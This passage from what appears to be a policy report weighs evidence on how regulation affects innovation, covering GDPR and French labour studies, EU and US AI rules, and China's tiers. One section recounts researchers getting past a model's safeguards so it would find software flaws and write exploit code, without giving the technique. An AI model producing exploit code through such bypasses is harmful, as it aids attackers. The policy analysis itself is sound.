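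A complete ban is less likely than a system of tiers. At a meeting held by China's Supreme People's Court in May 2026, the legal scholar Chen Bing proposed that developers of basic open-source technology should only have to file it with the government. Under his proposal, frontier technology would need a security assessment, and the most sensitive technology would in principle stay closed. The October proposal already resembles this system. It would make licences easy to get for most open models and ban a few kinds.

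Strict limits on the top tier could slow frontier development in a way that the content rules do not. If the best models stayed closed, Chinese companies could not build on one another's designs, as Moonshot did on DeepSeek's. Each would have to work out more for itself, using already scarce chips. Beijing could avoid some of this slowdown by letting companies share models within China, but weights that thousands of Chinese engineers can download would be hard to keep inside the country.

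## What do studies of other regulation show about innovation?

The best studies find that Europe's data protection law reduced investment in young technology companies and that French labour law reduced minor inventions. Small and new firms suffered most. Nobody has yet measured the effect of an AI rule nearly as well, in China or elsewhere.

Economists who study such laws estimate the counterfactual from a group that the law did not affect, or affected less.

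### Start-up investment after the GDPR

Since May 2018, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required companies to have a lawful basis, such as consent, to use people's personal data. Companies must also correct or delete the data on request, and they risk fines of up to 4% of their worldwide revenue for violations.

Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, compared investment deals in European and American start-ups before and after that date, a method economists call *difference-in-differences*. Suppose that European start-ups closed 100 deals a month before a law and 90 afterwards, while American ones went from 100 to 120. If Europe would otherwise have grown as America did, it would have had 120 deals a month, so the law reduced its deals by 30, or 25%, and not only by the 10 seen in the European figures.

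The method depends on that assumption. Jia and colleagues saw no noticeable difference between the European and American trends in their data, which makes it more believable but cannot prove it.

Their first version covered 21,726 deals over 15 months and found a 17.6% fall in the weekly number of European deals, relative to American ones. The published version used data from January 2014 to April 2019. It found a 26.1% fall in monthly deals, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). The fall was about 31% for ventures that relied heavily on data and 30.3% for those up to three years old. It was also larger in the first six months than in the next six, so part of it may have come from investors waiting to see how officials would enforce the law.

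Investors moving their money between regions can also exaggerate the effect. If a fund backs a company in Boston instead of one in Berlin, Europe loses a deal and America gains one, so the comparison counts the same decision twice. But the results were similar when the economists compared Europe with the rest of the world excluding the United States.

Two of the same economists later added a third comparison, between industries that use a lot of personal data and industries that use little. This controls for anything that affected all European start-ups equally, such as a weak economy. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) found that funding rounds with American investors and no European ones fell by 19.2% in the data-heavy European industries, relative to the others. That covers only one kind of deal, so it doesn't confirm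 the 26.1% figure, but it ties the loss more closely to data.

### Missing apps and smaller data stores

The most dramatic estimate comes from *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, in which Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. They attribute the disappearance of about a third of the available apps to the GDPR, and found that the number of new apps halved in the following quarters. Using a model of how users choose apps and how developers decide whether to launch them, they predict that long-run app use will be a third lower than it would have been without the law.

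These figures are less reliable than the ones on investment, because the study has no comparable group of apps that weren't subject to the law. If Google removed a lot of poor-quality apps in the same months, for example, a before-and-after comparison would wrongly include their loss in the GDPR's effect. The apps that stayed also became less intrusive, as NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* notes, and the estimate of lost innovation doesn't include that benefit.

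The halving of new apps matters more for AI than the loss of old ones. If nobody can tell in advance which newcomers will succeed, a rule that keeps out half of them may also keep out half of the future successes. China could lose future successes in the same way if its rules kept people from founding AI companies.

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) uses a large cloud provider's records of how much data its customers stored and how much computing they bought. The sample consists of 37,304 firms that used data centres only in Europe or only in the United States. Two years after the GDPR took effect, European firms had cut their storage by 26% and their computing by 15%, relative to similar American firms.

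Rules on data can also reduce computing, as the GDPR did, because firms need data to compute with. The study found that firms can't easily replace one with the other. When data became 10% more expensive relative to computing, software firms increased their ratio of computing to data by only about 4%.

The economists then estimated what the law cost. It raised the cost of data by 22% on average, but this had little effect on total costs:

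| Industry | Rise in the cost of data | Rise in the cost of data and computing together | Rise in total production costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 28.1% | 5.3% | 0.62% |
| Services | 20.3% | 3.3% | 0.16% |
| Manufacturing | 15.3% | 2.5% | 0.08% |

The effect shrinks because companies spend much more on computing than on storing data, and more on staff and equipment than on either. In software, data and computing together make up about 12% of costs, and 12% of 5.3% is roughly 0.6%.

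The last column covers only costs that grow with the amount of data. It leaves out one-time costs, such as setting up a system to manage personal data, and any harm to innovation, such as a start-up failing to find an investor. The small rise in production costs is therefore compatible with the large fall in investment.

### French companies that stay below 50 employees

Some rules apply only to firms above a certain size, so researchers can compare firms just below the cutoff with firms just above it. If the cutoff is 50 employees, a company with 49 is otherwise much like one with 50, and a sudden difference between them probably comes from the rule.

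Until 2018, French firms that reached 50 employees faced many new duties at once. They had to set up a works council, spend a minimum share of revenue on training and share profits with staff, among other things, according to *Regulation chills minor (but not radical) technological innovations* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2021). The full study, *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023), examines how these duties affected patents. Its sample was 182,347 firms, according to IDP's summary, *Regulation and Innovation*.

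Firms can choose to stay below 50 employees, so the economists looked for signs that they did. The share of firms that innovate drops just below that threshold. Growing demand for a firm's products normally encourages it to invent more, but firms just below the threshold responded less to such growth. A company with 48 employees may decide that a slightly better product isn't worth developing if the extra sales would mean growing to 52.

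Using a model of how firms grow, the economists estimate that the rules reduced innovation across the economy by about 5.4%. Four-fifths of the reduction comes from firms innovating less, and the rest from fewer new firms and more small ones.

The economists classified patents by how often later patents cited them and how new their wording was, and found that the loss was confined to minor improvements, with no loss of radical inventions. In a summary for the Cato Institute, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen explain that a firm that accepts the cost of crossing the size threshold will "swing for the fence", since it gains little from ending up just above it. For example, an invention that takes a company from 48 employees to 500 would justify the burden of a works council.

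AI rules have thresholds too, such as the number of users in China's rules on AI companions and the amount of training compute in California's SB 53. A company just below a threshold might hold back to avoid crossing it. But a frontier developer can't stay below California's threshold for long and remain at the frontier, so it has more reason to comply than to stop growing.

### The Porter hypothesis

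Regulation can also encourage innovation. In the 1990s, the economist Michael Porter argued that well-designed environmental rules lead companies to invent things that offset some or all of the cost of complying. A factory that has to cut its chemical waste, for example, might redesign its process and discover that it needs less of the chemical.

*Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026) distinguishes two versions of the Porter hypothesis. The weak version, that regulation prompts innovation, has some support. The strong version, that this innovation leaves companies better off than they would be without the rule, is still disputed.

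*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which argues for AI regulation, cites an analysis of 58 studies as confirming that environmental rules "consistently drive innovation", and says that the same logic applies to AI. Extending the finding to AI needs more evidence. A limit on pollution creates demand for cleaner technology, so patents in that field can rise while companies do less research on everything else. Jia and colleagues cite a 1997 study by Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer that found little connection between an industry's compliance costs and its patent applications. This result is a problem for both Porter's argument and the view that compliance costs generally suppress invention.

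The weak version probably holds for China's AI rules. A developer whose models must refuse some political questions and answer others will get better at controlling what they say. The strong version would require this to make the models better at mathematics or programming too, and nothing suggests that it does.

People make a similar argument about export controls when they say the chip shortage forced DeepSeek to become efficient. DeepSeek's methods save a lot of compute, but its founder still blamed a lack of compute for China's lag. The shortage may have prompted useful inventions without making the company better off than it would have been with more chips.

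### Have economists tested AI rules in the same way?

A few recent studies apply these methods to AI rules, but none of them measures the effect of a binding rule on frontier development.

In the most closely related study, Tomić and Dragičević compared European and American patent applications before and after three EU measures: the GDPR, the Green Deal on climate policy and the AI Act. The table shows patent growth in the field each measure targets.

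| Measure | Field | EU, all patents | US, all patents | EU, "high-quality" patents | US, "high-quality" patents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Computer security and cryptography | 23% | 47% | 71% | 44% |
| Green Deal | Climate technology | 20% | 3% | 21% | 8% |
| AI Act | Core AI methods | 98% | 79% | 127% | 105% |

Tomić and Dragičević conclude that none of the three laws suppressed innovation. Their data on the AI Act are too limited to support much of a conclusion, because the "after" period covers only 2021, when the European Commission had proposed the law but it had not yet been adopted. European governments were also spending heavily on AI and chips at the time, and Tomić and Dragičević acknowledge that they can't separate the law's effect from that of the spending.

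They also tried a more demanding test, *synthetic control*. They combined the United States, Britain, South Korea and Switzerland into an artificial "EU" whose share of AI patents had moved like the real one's before 2021. The real EU's share then exceeded the artificial one's by 3.8 percentage points. To check whether this could be chance, they repeated the exercise for 11 other countries, and the EU's result ranked seventh out of 12, in the middle of the range. The test could hardly have given a clear answer anyway, because even the most extreme of 12 results would occur by chance one time in 12, or 8%, and economists usually want less than 5%.

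The reversal for the GDPR in the "high-quality" columns is also weaker evidence than it looks. A patent counts as high-quality if its applicants come from more than one country or its inventors from at least three. The measure may partly reflect cooperation within Europe, since a joint patent by a French and a German company qualifies but one by a Californian and a Texan company does not. The patents are also for security and encryption, which companies need to comply with the GDPR, so counting them doesn't measure whether the law reduced innovation in the businesses that use personal data.

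Tomić and Dragičević also found that AI patents rose along with the number of EU policy documents on AI, and suggest that companies respond to early policy signals. But officials write more about AI when the technology is advancing quickly, so the documents could be a result of the progress rather than a cause. It is similarly hard to tell how China's rules affect progress, because Beijing tends to tighten them when the industry looks strong.

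Other studies measure how regulation affects users of AI. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, uses Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT, which investors had not expected, to compare the share prices of companies more and less exposed to the technology. This is a good way to estimate what access to a chatbot is worth to businesses, but it doesn't measure how the ban affected OpenAI's research. *Platform Recommendation Algorithms, Niche Market Entry, and Quality Competition*, by Cai, Han and Gu (2025), studies how British regulation of Amazon's recommendation algorithm affected sellers on the site, rather than the engineers who build the algorithm. A student thesis by Ion compares businesses' use of AI in France and Britain. With one country on each side, the comparison can't separate the effect of AI rules from that of other changes in either country, such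 as Britain's departure from the EU.

There seems to be no study of this kind on the Interim Measures. The nearest Chinese example is the research comparing industries affected by the 2021 guidelines for internet platforms with other industries.

A good comparison for the Interim Measures would be hard to find. They took effect everywhere in China on the same day, nine months after ChatGPT appeared. American developers are a poor control group because the United States had restricted chip sales to China only ten months earlier, so the comparison would mix the effects of the Measures and the chip restrictions. An economist could compare Chinese companies that serve the public, which the Measures cover, with companies that serve only businesses. But the rules led some companies to move from the first group to the second, and the comparison would count each move twice, as a loss to one group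 and a gain to the other, as with the start-ups in Berlin and Boston. China also has only a dozen or so developers near the frontier, too few for reliable statistics.

### Why small firms pay more

Demirer and colleagues found that the GDPR raised the cost of data by 29% for the smallest fifth of firms in their study and by 14% for the largest fifth. Some compliance work, such as writing procedures and hiring a lawyer, costs about the same whether a company has ten thousand customers or ten million.

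According to surveys that Demirer and colleagues cite, complying with the GDPR costs small and medium-sized businesses $1.7 million and large ones up to $70 million. In the first study by Jia and colleagues, half of the European deals raised less than $1.42 million. A start-up with that much money could not pay the average compliance cost for a smaller business, though a very young company should have less to do to comply. For comparison, $70 million is only 3.5% of what Moonshot raised in May 2026.

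Higher compliance costs for small firms can change which companies innovate. Jia and colleagues cite theoretical work by Silvana Krasteva and others in which these costs lead to more innovation inside established firms. In a survey described in Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*, a third of European developers at small technology companies said they had removed or downgraded features to comply with requirements. These are self-reports, so they can't show what the developers would have built under other rules.

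Even a government that cares only about today's frontier has reason to consider these costs, because some of the leading developers, though rich now, were small very recently. DeepSeek and Moonshot both started in 2023, and the GDPR did some of its greatest damage to companies up to three years old. DeepSeek had a hedge fund behind it, but a founder with an equally good idea and no such backer would have felt the burden much more.

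### Apps and patents are not training runs

The estimates by Demirer and colleagues allow a rough calculation for a frontier developer. Suppose data and computing make up 70% of its costs, instead of 12% as in ordinary software. If a law raises its data costs by 14%, as for the largest firms, and data account for 23% of what it spends on data and computing, its total costs rise by

0.14 × 0.23 × 0.70 ≈ 2.3%

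If compute needs fall threefold a year, a developer whose budget buys 2.3% less compute is about a week behind. The delay would not grow over time unless the cost did.

A week is short compared with a lag of two to eight months, but the calculation covers only higher prices. A rule does more damage if it makes some data unavailable at any price or takes up the best researchers' time. The cloud records also come from firms that mostly store business data, while language models learn from public text and code, much of which contains little personal information.

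Effects on the average firm may also be a poor guide to effects at the frontier, where a handful of companies make most of the progress. Europe could lose a third of its apps without losing any company capable of training a frontier model, or it could lose only a few start-ups, including one that would have become a company like DeepSeek. The French result is mildly reassuring because radical inventions survived, but an invention whose patent is often cited is still a much smaller undertaking than a frontier model.

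None of these studies concerns a rule like registration. The GDPR and the French labour rules impose continuing costs, so they are a better guide to China's rules on training data than to its approval process.

Rules can also change the direction of research. Carbon prices have moved patenting from combustion engines to cleaner technology, according to studies that Tomić and Dragičević cite. Aghion and colleagues found that French labour rules shifted invention towards machines that replace workers, so a strict labour law may increase demand for AI. If a company in China moved a tenth of its researchers from mathematical reasoning to content control, it would do as much research as before and might file as many patents, but its models would improve more slowly in mathematics, and this loss would show up only in test scores.

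## What has regulation done to AI releases in Europe and the United States?

European law has delayed American AI products by two to eighteen months, and in the summer of 2026 American officials kept three frontier models from most users for two to three weeks. Neither seems to have slowed work on the next models much. Europe has few frontier developers, but that was already true before its AI law.

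### Which parts of the AI Act apply now?

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024, but its duties start in stages. Since August 2, 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to follow its rules on documentation, copyright and training data. Developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. A developer whose model reaches the "systemic risk" threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but does not have to wait for an answer before releasing it.

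The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order it to withdraw a model. These powers are four months old, so there is little evidence yet of how they affect releases.

An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. It mainly postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that companies use in hiring or police use in investigations. The trade body Leaseurope says the start date for these rules moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI built into other products. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* says the rules were postponed because the technical standards companies need were not ready. The Omnibus also moved the duty to watermark AI-generated content to December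 2, 2026.

None of these changes postpones the duties on developers of general-purpose models, so the Omnibus helps a company that sells hiring software much more than one that trains a frontier model.

### Products that reached Europe late

The best-known delays came from laws on data protection and competition, not from the AI Act.

| Product | Released elsewhere | Released in the EU | Delay | Law the company blamed |
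|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | May 10, 2023 | July 13, 2023 | 64 days | GDPR (data protection) |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 28, 2024 | March 31, 2025 | 154 days | Digital Markets Act (competition) |
| Meta AI, an assistant in Meta's apps | September 2023 | March 2025 | About 18 months | GDPR |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 models that can read images | September 25, 2024 | Not licensed to EU companies | Withheld | GDPR |

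Google had planned to launch Bard in the EU in June 2023, but the Irish Data Protection Commission, which supervises many American technology companies in Europe, objected that it had not received Google's privacy assessment. Google launched Bard there a month later, with more information and controls for users.

Data protection law explains only part of Meta's 18-month delay. Meta had still not offered the assistant in the EU by June 2024, when the same Irish regulator asked it to stop its plans to train models on Europeans' public posts. Meta then postponed the European launch, and the assistant arrived nine months later.

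Apple's case allows a cleaner comparison because the Digital Markets Act covers the iPhone's operating system but not the Mac's. The act requires large platforms to open some of their features to competitors. Europeans could use Apple Intelligence in American English on a Mac in October 2024, but not on an iPhone until March 2025. The GDPR and the AI Act cover both devices, so they cannot explain the difference.

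Even so, Apple chose to wait, and it was campaigning against the Digital Markets Act. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, called the decision an open admission that the features would harm competition. Companies that dislike a law have a reason to blame it for delays, and outsiders rarely know whether the product was ready.

All four products came from American labs, which kept developing new models while Europeans waited. Only the Llama restriction directly affected European developers. A start-up in Munich could not build on Meta's image-reading models, which were available to a competitor in Boston.

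### Is regulation why Europe has so few frontier developers?

By Stanford HAI's count, American institutions produced 40 notable models in 2024, Chinese ones 15 and European ones three. The AI Act came too late to have caused Europe's shortfall. The Commission's original proposal, in April 2021, had no specific duties for general-purpose models, and legislators added them only after ChatGPT appeared. No developer of a general-purpose model had any duties under the Act until 2025, although the prospect of them may have put off some investors earlier.

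The GDPR is harder to rule out, because it took effect in 2018 and reduced investment in young technology companies. But Europe had already lost its best candidate, DeepMind, which was founded in London in 2010 and sold to Google in 2014. The sale gave DeepMind far more money and computing power than it could have raised alone.

Britain offers a rough test of the AI Act's effect. It left the EU in 2020 and has no general AI law, yet its only frontier developer is still DeepMind, which Google owns. Britain kept the GDPR's rules, so this comparison doesn't test the effect of data protection law.

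The AI Act also applies to American and Chinese companies that sell their models in the EU. It could still put European developers at a disadvantage, because they are smaller and depend more on European customers.

Europe has much less money for start-ups. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness found that the EU raised 5% of the world's venture capital, compared with 52% for the United States and 40% for China.

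The French company Mistral has had less money and computing power than its leading American competitors. Three researchers from Meta and Google DeepMind founded it in 2023, the year that DeepSeek and Moonshot started. In September 2025 Mistral raised €1.7 billion, or about $2 billion, most of it from the Dutch chip equipment maker ASML. Anthropic raised $13 billion that month. Mistral trained its Large 3 model, released that December, on 3,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips. A year earlier, Elon Musk's company xAI had a cluster of 100,000 H100s, which calculate about as fast.

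Money and chips explain why Mistral trails the American leaders, but not why it trails Moonshot. Moonshot's $2 billion round in May 2026 was about the same size as Mistral's, and Moonshot has had worse access to Nvidia's chips and faces stricter rules when it launches a chatbot. Its models have still come closer to the frontier than Mistral's. This comparison counts against regulation as the main explanation for Europe's shortfall, and shows that capital isn't the whole explanation either. China's larger supply of researchers, its lower salaries and its companies' habit of building on one another's models probably explain much of the remaining difference.

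Europe's market is also fragmented, partly by regulation, which puts its companies at a disadvantage. The EU has 24 official languages and, by Draghi's count, more than 270 regulators for digital networks. The International Monetary Fund has estimated that barriers between EU countries are equivalent to a tariff of about 110% on services, though other economists think that figure is too high. A Chinese company deals with one set of national rules for 1.4 billion people. Complying with one strict rule can cost less than complying with 27 milder ones that differ from country to country. American companies make the same argument about state laws.

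Mistral's managers see regulation as a burden. In July 2025 its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, and dozens of other European business leaders signed an open letter asking the EU to pause parts of the AI Act for two years. Mistral also agreed that month to follow the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, so it evidently thought it could meet the code's requirements.

### Washington withdraws a model

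In June 2026, the United States had no law requiring approval of AI models, but within four weeks its government had withdrawn two models and delayed a third.

Trump's order of June 2, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a voluntary scheme for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking ability. Developers can then give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, so the public may have to wait longer than 30 days. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the scheme could miss important models if developers declined to take part.

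Anthropic released two new models a week later, on June 9. Mythos 5 went to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems. Fable 5 was the same underlying model with much stronger safeguards, and anyone could use it.

On June 12, Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department under export control law. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched off both models for all customers.

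A report by Amazon researchers prompted the order. They had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tested other models on the same tasks. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that all the models tested, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could write the code. If that is right, the order kept very little from hackers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, though researchers at CAISI agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

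Anthropic trained an additional filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and the government lifted the order on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1, after 19 days. Mythos 5 had returned for some American organisations after June 26, but Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other partners.

OpenAI was meanwhile preparing GPT-5.6, which it released on June 26 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. In a post quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone that day. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that about 20 companies got access and that the government had approved them. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that OpenAI had shared their names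 with officials.

The White House cleared a general release for July 9, Holmberg (2026) reported in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*. The government's request delayed public access by 13 days. This is an unusually clear measurement of a regulatory delay because Altman had said when OpenAI planned to launch.

### Is this a licensing system?

Critics on the left and right concluded that the voluntary scheme had become compulsory. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the order against Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, had already called the scheme a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime", even though the order disclaims licensing.

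The legal basis for the Commerce Department's action is also uncertain. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog says export control law is a strained fit for the action. A Biden administration rule would have added some models' weights to the list of controlled goods, but the Trump administration had rescinded it in May 2025.

The government reportedly completed the scheme in early August but did not publish it. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) still could not establish which models the scheme covered or whether companies could share them with foreign governments.

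Anthropic and OpenAI objected to the process more than to the idea of review. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a law with clear and fair procedures. It also warned that withdrawing models over such a narrow flaw would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if officials applied the same standard to every developer. Officials did not apply it to OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 came out two weeks later even though the company acknowledged that no safeguard is sufficient on its own. OpenAI said that such restrictions should not become the long-term default.

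### Access or development?

The interventions mainly affected access to models that the two companies had already finished. Neither the order nor the request stopped them from training new ones. Anthropic released its next model, Opus 5, on July 24, according to the programmer Simon Willison. The rapid American releases of September and October suggest that the interventions did not seriously slow development, though nobody knows whether those models would otherwise have come out a few weeks earlier.

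The ban on foreign employees' access to the model was the greatest danger to development, because researchers use the newest models in their own work. A short ban does little harm, but a permanent one could do a lot. As an illustration, suppose that a third of a laboratory's researchers are foreign nationals and that the new model makes every researcher 20% faster. If the foreign nationals lose access, the laboratory as a whole works about 5.6% more slowly. It loses about one day of progress over 19 days and about 20 days over a year.

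Safety work also takes up researchers and compute. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number working on safeguards. After the launch, it promised to provide technical staff and a "significant compute allocation" to the government for testing. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one of Nvidia's older A100 chips for automated attempts to break GPT-5.6's safeguards. That is less than a tenth of the computing power DeepSeek used for V3's final training, and a very small share of what a leading American company has. Both companies would have done some of this work without pressure from officials.

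The new filter made Fable 5 slightly less useful. Anthropic says it flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and the older Opus 4.8 then answers them. A benchmark run through the public service might show a lower score, but the underlying model is unchanged, and Anthropic's engineers could still use the full model to build the next one.

### Did Chinese companies gain from the gap?

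Several analysts expected the suspension to help China. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, thought it could greatly increase the use of open models, because no government can switch off a model that a company has already downloaded. Shen (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine*, thought it gave Z.ai an opportunity. Stratfor (2026), in *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, warned that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell their models.

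Traffic on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch easily between companies' models, gives some idea of what happened. The table shows approximate weekly use in trillions of tokens, calculated from each company's share of the total.

| Week in June 2026 | All models | Anthropic | Z.ai's GLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2–8, before Fable 5 | 24 | 4.6 | 0 |
| June 9–15, Fable 5 released and withdrawn | 29 | 6.0 | 0 |
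| June 16–22, GLM-5.2's weights published | 32 | 5.7 | 1.5 |
| June 23–29 | 32 | 5.6 | 2.1 |

Anthropic's traffic fell by only about 0.4 trillion tokens and stayed above its level before Fable 5 came out, so most customers probably used its other models. If Anthropic had kept its share of the growing total, it would have had about 1 trillion more tokens in the last week. Even if all of those had gone to GLM, they would explain only half of GLM's gain. The rest must have other causes, most obviously that GLM-5.2 was new.

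Chinese models kept gaining after Fable 5 returned. In July they took all five top places on OpenRouter for the first time, according to Minevich's *The AI ‘death zone’ is here* (2026). Global Times reported in *Chinese AI models sweep top spots in major rankings* (2026) that they handled 3.7 times as many tokens as American models in the week to August 9. The suspension was over by then, so price is a better explanation than the suspension. Chan and O'Brien's *Cheaper, open and intelligent* (2026) found that American companies such as Coinbase were switching to Chinese models to cut costs.

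OpenRouter's figures probably overstate how much business moved, because its customers can change models in minutes and many care a lot about price. Large companies often buy directly from a developer under longer contracts. For them, the more important effect may be lasting doubt about whether an American model will still be available next month, and June's traffic figures cannot measure that doubt.

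Its late release does not seem to have hurt GPT-5.6. An article that Willison quotes says the launch helped raise OpenAI's annualised revenue by 35% within the quarter, to more than $40 billion.

### What California's law has cost so far

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and they must publish a report on each new frontier model by the day they release it. They must tell the state's emergency services office about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. They must also regularly send that office a summary of the risks from models they use internally. A violation can cost up to $1 million.

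There seem to be no public figures on the cost of complying with SB 53. It is probably small for the largest companies, which were publishing safety policies and model reports before the law. If OpenAI employed 50 people full-time on compliance at $500,000 each per year, they would cost $25 million a year, or about 0.06% of its revenue. The maximum fine for one violation equals 13 minutes of OpenAI's revenue.

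OpenAI has proposed copying SB 53 and similar laws from New York and Illinois into federal law, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). This suggests that OpenAI does not find SB 53 very expensive. But the proposal would also stop states from adding their own rules, which could be worth more to OpenAI than SB 53 costs.

### Who has to wait, and for how long?

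The United States has two systems, because the federal government and California regulate different things.

| System | What triggers it | How long it takes | Does it reach a model before public release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's registration | Offering a generative AI service to the public | Weeks to months for a first chatbot; no visible wait for new versions | Yes, and the provider needs approval |
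| EU AI Act | Offering a general-purpose model in the EU, with more duties above 10²⁵ calculations | No waiting period | Yes, through documents and notification, but without approval |
| US federal government | Hacking ability above a classified threshold, or a security concern | Up to 30 days before release to partners; 13 days for GPT-5.6 and 19 for Fable 5 in practice | Yes for GPT-5.6; officials acted against Fable 5 three days after its release |
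| California's SB 53 | Training with more than 10²⁶ calculations | No waiting period | Only through reports, some of them on internal models |

China's system is clearly the slowest for new companies, but in mid-2026 the longest documented waits for established developers releasing a new flagship model were in the United States. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 that July without any visible delay, although outsiders cannot tell whether Chinese officials examined it beforehand.

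The American interventions were also the hardest to predict. A Chinese company can read the pass marks in a published standard before it starts collecting data. In the United States, Anthropic tested Fable 5's safeguards with the American and British governments for weeks before launch, but still had to withdraw the model within hours of receiving a letter that gave no details of the problem.
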